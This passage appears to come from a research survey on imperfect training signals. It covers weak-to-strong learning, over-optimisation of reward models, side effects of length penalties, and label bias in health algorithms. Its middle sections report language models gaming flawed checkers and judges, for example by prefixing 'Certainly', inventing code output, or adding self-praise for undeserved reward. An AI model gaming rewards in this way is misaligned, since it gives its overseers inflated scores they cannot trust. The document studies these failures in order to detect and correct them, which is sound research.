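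*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact formula that does not need this assumption. In its simplest form, the student's error is the error it would have made with perfect labels, plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. The paper describes two cases in which the supervisor's error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This would happen, for example, if the student's error with perfect labels were 2 and the supervisor's error had components of 1 and 4, with the student able to represent only the smaller component in the first case and only the larger in the second. The supervisor's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict what the student will inherit. The formula applies to learners whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, such as a simple predictor fitted to a frozen representation, but not to the training of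 a whole language model.

Other theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. In the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student copies the supervisor's error along the directions it learns and greatly reduces it in other directions. If the supervisor misses part of the truth, the student misses it too, even if it could have learned that part from better labels. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that a supervisor's mistakes affect the student only if the student's main internal features can express them.

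A student does not necessarily copy an error just because it has the capacity to represent it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations of why students outperform their supervisors by whether they assume that the student has more capacity, that it has a stronger or different penalty on complex solutions, or that its training stops before it has learned the supervisor's errors. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove the penalty explanation for a case where the student's penalty compensates for one that was too weak in the supervisor's own training.

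The similarity of the two models also affects which errors are passed on. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks and attributes the students' gains to complementary knowledge. A student that starts at 60 percent accuracy and learns from a supervisor with 70 percent can reach 75 percent if each model can answer questions the other cannot. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers a supervisor that has learned to rely on a misleading feature, such as the background of a photograph in image classification. The student inherits less of the resulting error when the two models represent such features differently.

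A student tends to copy an error that it can easily predict from the features it uses, and to average away one that looks random to it. One model may easily learn a bias that another cannot detect. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to represent them. Expecting the same with human supervisors would be risky because, as Burns and colleagues note, their students had not learned to imitate small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes.

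### When the model chooses what to submit

In weak-to-strong training, the student does not influence which examples the supervisor labels. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers that are evaluated, so it can produce more of the answers the evaluator wrongly accepts and fewer of the ones the evaluator wrongly rejects.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built various errors into an otherwise perfect checker for sums of decimals. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a certain notation also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that notation. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted anything that contained the word "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of mostly sound reasoning, but their accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python",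 they wrote code with invented output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python", compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker.

The loss of accuracy depended on how often the trigger appeared at the start, multiplied by how much higher answers with the trigger scored than answers without it. The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. The model did not exploit a trigger that earned the undeserved reward only half the time. Shapira and colleagues' formula for the spread of a behaviour contains the same two quantities, a starting rate and a difference in reward.

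Errors in real checkers are often harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies sets of software tests that accept some faulty programs. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any of three model families, but it shrank in only one. Nearly half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that models tolerate a great deal of noise. Much of its noise consists of wrong answers that a model produced and the experimenters then used as the answer key. Gupta and Joshi attribute the apparent conflict to this kind of error, which, unlike random flips, follows the model's own mistakes. They report that accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points when 10 percent of the key was wrong in this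 way, and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

### Planting a bias in a judge

The experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a judge's score rose by 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, also shows how long a model takes to find a bias. In their set-up, called CHERRL, Qwen3.5-27B serves as both the judge that applies the rubric and the judge that detects the feature. It is much larger than the model they trained, Qwen3-4B. The instruction-following tasks come from the VerInstruct dataset and the health questions from HealthBench.

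Wang and colleagues date the onset of exploitation to the step when the total score has diverged from the rubric score and the feature has become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds for these two signs and used the step that came up most often. The table gives the onset for the six runs in which the model exploited the bonus.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
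|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

*Discoverability* is how soon the model finds the bias. Wang and colleagues relate it to an odds ratio measured over the first 60 steps, before exploitation begins. This ratio is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 20 percent of successful answers and 30 percent of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be 0.25/0.43, or about 0.58. A ratio below one means that the feature tends to accompany poor answers, so training for quality discourages the feature.

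Within each dataset, a lower odds ratio went with a later onset. Chance alone would produce this ordering in both datasets one time in 36, so the pattern is suggestive but far from certain. The ratio also varies with the number of steps it is measured over. For the fixed layout, it was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60. Onset also came earlier with larger bonuses. On the health questions, the model began exploiting particular words at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

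*Exploitability* describes how fast the behaviour spreads once the model has found it. In five of the six runs, the behaviour surged within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was the fixed layout, which required a strict three-part structure. To test whether the layout was hard to write, the researchers asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature directly. It succeeded every time with particular words, 99 percent of the time with blessings and 95 percent with self-praise, but only 66 percent with the layout. During training, a larger bonus brought the onset forward but did not make the layout spread faster. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

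The biased training also reduced the models' abilities. The next table gives scores on IFBench, an instruction-following test, for models trained on VerInstruct, and on HealthBench's own test for models trained on the health questions.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric score without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
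| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for fixed layout | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Bonus for blessings | not exploited | 43.2 |

In instruction following, all three biased models did worse than the starting model. On the health questions, the models rewarded for particular words and for blessings still improved a little, but they lost most of the gain that unbiased training would have brought. A benchmark judged by a language model can miss such losses. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge is biased toward some of the same habits.

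The rubric score, which CHERRL uses as its clean reference, comes from a language model and is "unbiased" only in that it contains no added bonus. To check it, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand. Their grades differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is small compared with a bonus of 0.5, but an average absolute difference does not show whether the judge consistently errs in one direction. If the judge already favours long answers, that preference affects both the rubric score and the total, so subtracting one from the other removes it. CHERRL can therefore show how a model learns a planted bias, but not how much of the judge's own bias it learns.

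A longer run, a larger bonus or a different starting model might have led to exploitation in the two settings where none occurred, blessings in instruction following and the fixed layout on health questions. If Wang and colleagues had stopped every run at step 400, self-praise would have looked harmless on both datasets. They suspect that the two features went unexploited because they were rare, and rarity can delay discovery for a long time. A feature that appears in one answer in 100,000 would turn up about once in 390 steps if each step sampled 256 answers, and a single appearance may not be enough for the model to learn it. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, training can never create a behaviour whose starting probability is exactly zero, but a language model gives almost any text some small probability.

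## What further optimisation does to a flawed score

Optimisation moves a model towards the highest-scoring answers, which are rare in the starting model's ordinary output. A score can match quality closely on the answers that developers usually check and still be badly wrong about those that training or selection favours. The damage depends on how large the errors become at the highest scores and whether the wrongly scored answers are bad.

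### The winner's curse

When several bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest bid usually comes from someone who has overestimated it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies this *winner's curse* to best-of-N. Suppose 100 essays all deserve 6 out of 10, and a teacher's marks vary around 6 with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest mark will be about 7.25 on average. The extra 1.25 points are error, even though the errors across all 100 marks average zero.

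Selection still helps when the answers differ in quality. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. Half the variance in scores then comes from quality, so answers that score s have an average quality of s/2.

| N | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average quality | Quality if the score were exact |
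|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between score and quality widens as N grows, but quality keeps rising, so this kind of error only makes selection less efficient. If the error is noise, scoring the chosen answer again will reveal most of the exaggeration, but this doesn't work with a reward model, which gives the same answer the same score every time.

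Further optimisation lowers quality when the score's errors favour bad answers. Suppose the score is exact for 999 answers in 1,000, and the other contains a trick that earns a score of 5 despite a quality of −3. Score and quality have a correlation of 0.97 across the starting model's answers, and a developer who read 100 of them at random would miss the trick about nine times out of ten.

| N | Chance that the chosen answer contains the trick | Average score | Average quality |
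|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 5.0 | −3.0 |

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that average quality changes direction at most once as N grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem can't hold for every relation between score and quality. In the example of the trick, about one ordinary answer in 3.5 million scores above 5. At N = 10 million the best ordinary answer usually wins and average quality climbs back to nearly 5, so it has changed direction twice. If average quality rises and then falls as the score increases, there is a single peak as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding this peak needs the true quality of a sample of answers as well as their scores.

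### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on comparisons labelled by this model, then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold-standard model's score.

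Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They found that the gain in gold score follows

best-of-N: d(a − c d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − c log d),

where a and c are positive constants that depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from.

For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is a − 2cd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2c) with a gain of a²/(4c). The gain falls to zero at d = a/c, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − c − c log d, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/c − 1), where the gain is c × d. The gain falls to zero at d = exp(a/c), about 2.7 times as far out. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

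With invented constants of a = 1 and c = 0.2, the gain from best-of-N peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. Researchers usually calculate the KL divergence of best-of-N as log N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak is at about 1,400 samples. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and c = 0.4, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and falls to zero at about 148.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extended these curves to DPO and similar methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted well. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so their data are not enough to tell whether the formula should include a logarithm. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not relieve the over-optimisation and may have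 made it worse.

The rise and fall also appears in recent training against reward models learned from human preferences. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on clinical counselling and, separately, on creative writing. They estimated quality with an outside benchmark for each task. The counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8, while both reward-model scores kept rising. By the end, about 60 percent of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

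*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains the square root in the law and adds the amount of preference data as a variable. It models answer quality as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a trained model is at KL divergence K from the starting model, its average gain in quality is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The average gain can therefore grow at most in proportion to d = √K, even with a perfect evaluator.

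The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers and carries no information about any others. The best any method can do is find the best of those answers, which limits the gain to roughly σ√(2 log M), ignoring how many of them suit a given prompt. Up to a constant factor, the achievable gain is therefore the smaller of √K and √(log M). Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow in line with log M. A smaller K leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one risks over-optimisation.

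They tested how peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit to √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M itself. A linear fit to log M explained 99.0 percent, and only the larger proxies gave reason to prefer the square root. Under either form, extra data bring small returns. Using 500 times as many comparisons raises √(log M) by 40 percent.

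In the experiments with a gold reward model, that model defines quality, so any bias it has counts as quality. The curves show how far a proxy departs from the gold model under further optimisation. If human raters share a bias, more comparisons will make their approval peak higher and later in optimisation, but quality may start to fall well before that peak.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty can completely fail to protect quality if extreme errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the error is *heavy-tailed*, some models reach arbitrarily high scores under the penalty yet are no better than the starting model. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

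An example shows why this condition matters. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t² for every t above 1, and the high scores are all error. The average score is 2. Suppose the model then changes so that one answer in 1,000 comes from those scoring above a million, and the rest stay as before. The average score rises to about 2,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.02, because 99.9 percent of answers are unchanged and the divergence grows with the logarithm of how rare the new answers were. If the model changed fewer answers but took them from even higher scores, it could raise the average without limit while the KL divergence shrank towards zero.

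If the chance of a score above t were exp(−t) instead, the same change would raise the average from 1 to about 1,000 at a KL divergence of about 1,000, so the penalty would grow as fast as the reward. The exact solution divides by Z, the starting model's average of exp(s/β). For a heavy-tailed score, Z is infinite however large β is, so no best model exists. Actual scores have some upper limit, but a very high one offers little protection.

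Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed error: as the penalty weakens, the best model reaches arbitrarily high quality. This result applies in the limit and requires that ever better answers exist. In the trick example, the error never exceeds 8 points and quality eventually recovers, but best-of-10,000 still returns the trick almost every time. When Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, the results were consistent with light tails. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world.

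### A length penalty with side effects

If developers know that a score favours long answers, they can try to remove that bias before optimising. In CHERRL this would have been easy, because the researchers had added the bonus themselves. With a real reward model, developers have to estimate the bias, and correcting it can change other behaviour.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a widely used reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. They subtracted λ points from each score for every 100 tokens (short pieces of text) in the answer. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and did four runs for each value.

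| Measure after 600 steps | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues call this *bias substitution*, because the correction redirects optimisation pressure from one biased feature to another. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly.

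The runs without a penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty must have caused the change. How it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues point to reward models' bias against hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five reward models became 22.6 percent less accurate on average when the correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty. But the penalty would discourage hedging even if the reward model had no such bias, because a 15-token hedge loses 1.2 points at λ = 8. Shorter answers may also leave less room for reasoning, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

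Lamparth and colleagues also chose the size of the penalty by hand rather than setting it to cancel a measured bias. Fein and colleagues had already listed this reward model among several newer ones that penalise wordy answers to mathematics questions, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and had apparently overcorrected. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a common remedy can do harm, but weaker evidence about the effect of removing a real length bias exactly.

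A simple model shows how even an exact correction can have side effects. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of length, confidence and quality, and all three follow a normal distribution among the starting model's answers. The exact solution then shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the score, divided by β. If length has weight w in the score, removing it changes

average confidence by −w × Cov(length, confidence)/β

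average quality by −w × Cov(length, quality)/β.

For example, suppose each feature is measured in standard deviations and w/β is 0.5. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, the correction raises confidence by 0.25. If they also tend to be somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.3, it lowers quality by 0.15. Confidence rises even though the score's own weight on it has not changed, because rewarding length had been lowering it.

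Features of real answers vary together in this way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. After controlling for the model and the prompt, they found that answers endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, though it did not measurably increase it in their training experiment.

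### What a fixed audit can detect

Developers often test a correction to a score on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and prepared answers such as a reward-model benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible outcomes of then training on the corrected score. They compare true quality and every biased feature except the corrected one with the results of training on the original score.

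| True quality | Other biased features unchanged | Another biased feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Whether a correction works can also depend on the audit set used to estimate the bias, so one fitted to human judgements may succeed where one fitted to a language model's judgements fails.

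They prove that no measurement on a fixed audit set can always tell successful mitigation from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. The proof uses the simple model above, in which the score is length plus confidence plus quality and the correction subtracts length. It compares four starting models that differ only in how length varies with the other two features. The table gives a version with β = 1 and the signs chosen so that substitution raises confidence.

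| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same audit set, score and correction, so every result computed from these three is the same too. Only the starting model differs, and the audit contains no information about it.

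The theorem therefore applies to audits that are separate from the model in training. If the audit set consists of the starting model's own answers and their true quality is known, developers can weight each answer by exp(s/β) to estimate what training on either score would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training concentrates on answers that the starting model rarely gives, because a sample will contain few or none of them.

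A change of scale can also go undetected in rankings on an audit set. Halving every difference in score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. A correction that shrinks the scores may therefore appear to reduce a bias when it has only weakened the optimisation of everything, including quality.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that the outcomes can be told apart by comparing answers from a model optimised on the original score with answers from one optimised on the corrected score. The comparison requires a measure of true quality and a list of the other biased features. A feature missing from the list can still change unnoticed. They recommend testing with at least two starting models, using best-of-N or a short training run, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy each time.

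Lamparth and colleagues looked for such evidence in 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found it in none. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only when the team retested the methods. Another twelve reported that quality improved after optimisation but did not track the other biased features. The remaining thirteen did not measure quality after optimisation.

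One of the retested methods estimates how scores vary with length across a whole dataset and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But optimisation compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer reward models tended to give shorter answers higher scores after the correction. For three of them, the correlation between score and length was stronger than before. On mathematics questions, best-of-N accuracy with one reward model fell by 3.6 percentage points.

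### Corrections that report success

Other methods edit the reward model itself, and some hold up under optimisation. Fein and colleagues average the reward model's internal activations over wordy answers and over concise ones, and remove the direction that separates the two averages. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, learn a separate edit to the reward model's final layer for each of several features, including length, confidence and sycophancy, and choose which edits to combine for each dataset. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, find the neurons most correlated with five style features and fix each neuron at its median value. These neurons make up less than 2 percent of the total.

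| Correction | Optimisation | Quality, before → after correction | Biased features, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues, length | Best-of-64 | Mathematics accuracy 62.1% → 62.8% | Correlation of score with length 0.076 → 0.007 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | Judged quality 4.29 → 4.53 out of 10 | Words 331 → 285; sycophancy 0.08 → 0.04 |
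| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | Reinforcement learning | Judged quality 4.02 → 4.01 out of 10 | Words 318 → 291; sycophancy 0.11 → 0.03 |
| Shinoda and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | DPO on the reward model's choices | Win rate 47.5% → 50.1% | Answer length 2,193 → 2,201 |

The results from Liu and colleagues are the strongest, because they trained models on the edited scores and then measured several biases. Training Qwen3-4B on the original score had raised its average answer from 274 words to 331, and the edit removed most of that increase. Sycophancy also fell below its level before training. In the classification by Lamparth and colleagues, any change in another biased feature counts against a correction aimed at a single bias, even a welcome one, so interpreting a label such as "contaminated success" requires checking the direction of the change. Liu and colleagues' main results do not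 include confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that worsened under the length penalty, and their quality ratings come from a single judge, Claude Sonnet 5.

Shinoda and colleagues report a higher win rate after their neuron edit, but the trained model's answers were as long as before, so the gain is not evidence that they removed a length bias. A plain length penalty on the same reward model cut the average length to 1,571, but the win rate fell to 40.2 percent. When the same reward model supplied the preferences for training Gemma-2-9B, the neuron edit lowered the win rate from 57.2 to 56.6 percent.

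Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on their corrected scores, so their evidence covers only selection. On AlpacaEval, their correction raised the length-adjusted win rate with four of the five reward models, but it failed for sycophancy. Even on questions the reward models could otherwise answer, they preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Removing a direction associated with agreement could not reduce this without also making the reward models less likely to favour agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses.

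Baldo and colleagues built Dynalize, a method that adds corrections during training, based on the model's current answers. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes at most one new penalty. A judge then checks every answer and subtracts half a point for each penalised habit. The counselling score ended at 3.80 on the benchmark instead of 3.37, and the creative writing score at 60.5 instead of 54.8. Dynalize adds each penalty only after a habit has begun to spread. Replies that opened with "Okay" multiplied just as they had without Dynalize, until a penalty covered them explicitly.

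They also retrained the reward model on the habits that Dynalize had discovered. A language model trained against the retrained reward model alone still learned to exploit the score, and adding penalties during training still gave better results.

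## Bias in the objective and bias in the data

Correcting a score helps only if the score is the source of the bias. A model can also be biased because its training examples were unrepresentative, or because the model it was trained from was already biased. The easiest way to tell these sources apart is to ask what would remove the bias.

A bias belongs to the *objective* if measuring something else would remove it but unlimited representative data would not. It belongs to the *data* if it would persist under a correct objective until the developers corrected the sample.

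If a teacher adds a point to long essays, a model trained on those marks will overrate long essays. This bias is in the objective, so it would remain if the teacher marked more essays the same way, but marking for content alone would remove it. The model will also overrate long essays if a fair teacher marks all the short essays but only those long essays that won prizes. Every mark is then correct and the bias is in the data, so the solution is to add the missing long essays rather than change the marking scheme.

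A little algebra separates the two errors. Take all outputs that look the same to the model, such as all long essays. Let q be their average quality, m the average score they would receive if the evaluator scored every one, and m′ the average score of those in the sample. With enough data and squared error, the model predicts m′, and its error is

m′ − q = (m − q) + (m′ − m).

The first bracket is bias in the objective and the second is bias in the data. If long essays deserve 6 on average and prize-winning ones deserve 8, the fair teacher's model errs by 0 + 2. The biased teacher's model errs by 1 + 0 on a representative sample and by 1 + 2 on the prize-winners. If the school instead sent a random tenth of the long essays, m′ would be a noisier but unbiased estimate of m.

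Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues proposed earlier. It involves imagining a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and identifying the concerns that remain, which are usually about what the developers chose to measure.

### Wrong labels, missing examples and missing outcomes

A label is the value recorded for a training example, such as a mark, a diagnosis or a rater's choice. *Label bias* is systematic error in the labels. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, distinguish three kinds, which can occur together:

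- A *construct gap* arises when the label records something other than the target, as when a university uses grades to stand for a student's success.
- *Label measurement bias* arises when an instrument measures the right thing but errs more for some people. Pulse oximeters missed low blood oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.
- *Human labelling bias* comes from the people who assign the labels. Annotators are more likely to mark a tweet as offensive if it is in African American English.

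Li and colleagues formally define label bias as a difference between groups in the probability that a label is correct. Their definition is narrower than the one used here, which also covers errors that affect everyone equally. Their definition also misses some unequal treatment. If 10 percent of labels are wrong in each of two groups, the labels count as unbiased under it, even if all the errors in one group help its members and all the errors in the other harm them.

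Li and colleagues point out that data alone cannot reveal label bias, because whether a label is biased depends on what the model is for. Income is a correct label for a model meant to predict income, but a biased one for a model meant to predict skill. So although biased labels are part of the dataset, they act like a bias in the objective, because they define what the model learns to predict.

With *unrepresentative sampling*, the labels may all be correct, but some kinds of example are rare or absent. With *selectively observed outcomes*, the outcomes of some examples are missing. Guerdan and colleagues give the case of courts that want to predict reoffending but can see whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge grants it.

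Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Half have family support, which the judge knows about but the model's data omit. If released, 20 percent of those with support would reoffend, compared with 60 percent of the rest. If the judge releases only those with support, a model trained on the outcomes will predict a 20 percent risk for anyone with that record, although the true average is 40 percent. Releasing a random sample of defendants would correct this error, but more cases from the same judge or a perfect measure of reoffending would not. Courts usually record rearrest instead of reoffending, and the difference between the two may add to the error.

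Past decisions can also change the outcomes themselves. If a support programme works, the people it helped will look low-risk in the records, and a model trained on those records will underestimate their risk without help.

### Cost as a proxy for need

Many US health systems give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial software to find those patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

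The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted costs were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

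The score used cost as a proxy for need for care. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, subsequent care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also indicated that Black patients were sicker.

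The gap arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to care, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a perfect prediction of cost would still understate Black patients' needs, so the algorithm fails the Oracle Test.

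To measure the effect on access, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at that cutoff were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They then tested the cause by changing the label. They trained three new algorithms on the same patients and inputs, again without race. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3 percent.

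| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Since only the label differed, the label must have caused the change from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. The new figure is still well below the 46.5 percent in the simulation, partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, whereas an algorithm has to predict them. The new label is also a proxy. A doctor can record an illness only in someone who sees a doctor, so the label may still understate the needs of people with poor access to care.

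The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting an index that combined health and cost, with the same inputs and training process, cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Human review had made much less difference. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of the patients the hospital enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that enrolled patients by score alone. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

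The inputs may matter as well as the label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the case to study the choice of risk factors. A model can reproduce a label bias only as far as its inputs let it predict that bias, as with the teacher who favoured essays with an odd number of words. Leaving out race did not remove the bias in this case, probably because insurance claims contain many other signs of how much care a person tends to receive.

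### Why more of the same data does not help

If a model performs badly for one group, collecting more examples from that group helps when examples are missing but not when their labels are wrong.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the two problems experimentally in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. In some runs they removed a disadvantaged group's examples from the training data, and in others they changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. They tested the models on unaltered data. The table covers four of their eight settings and shows the gap, in percentage points, between the shares of positive cases that the model identified in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups.

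| Task and disadvantaged group | No change | Group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Chest conditions, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, people with dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Employment, ethnic minorities | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Changing a fifth of the positive labels did at least as much harm as removing the group altogether. The algebra above suggests why removal often did so little harm. If the inputs predict the outcome in the same way for both groups, a model can learn the relationship from one and apply it to the other.

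Label bias did the most harm where the inputs revealed a person's group. In the employment data, the inputs revealed relatively little about group membership, and the gap hardly grew. In the income data, removing the inputs most closely related to gender weakened the effect.

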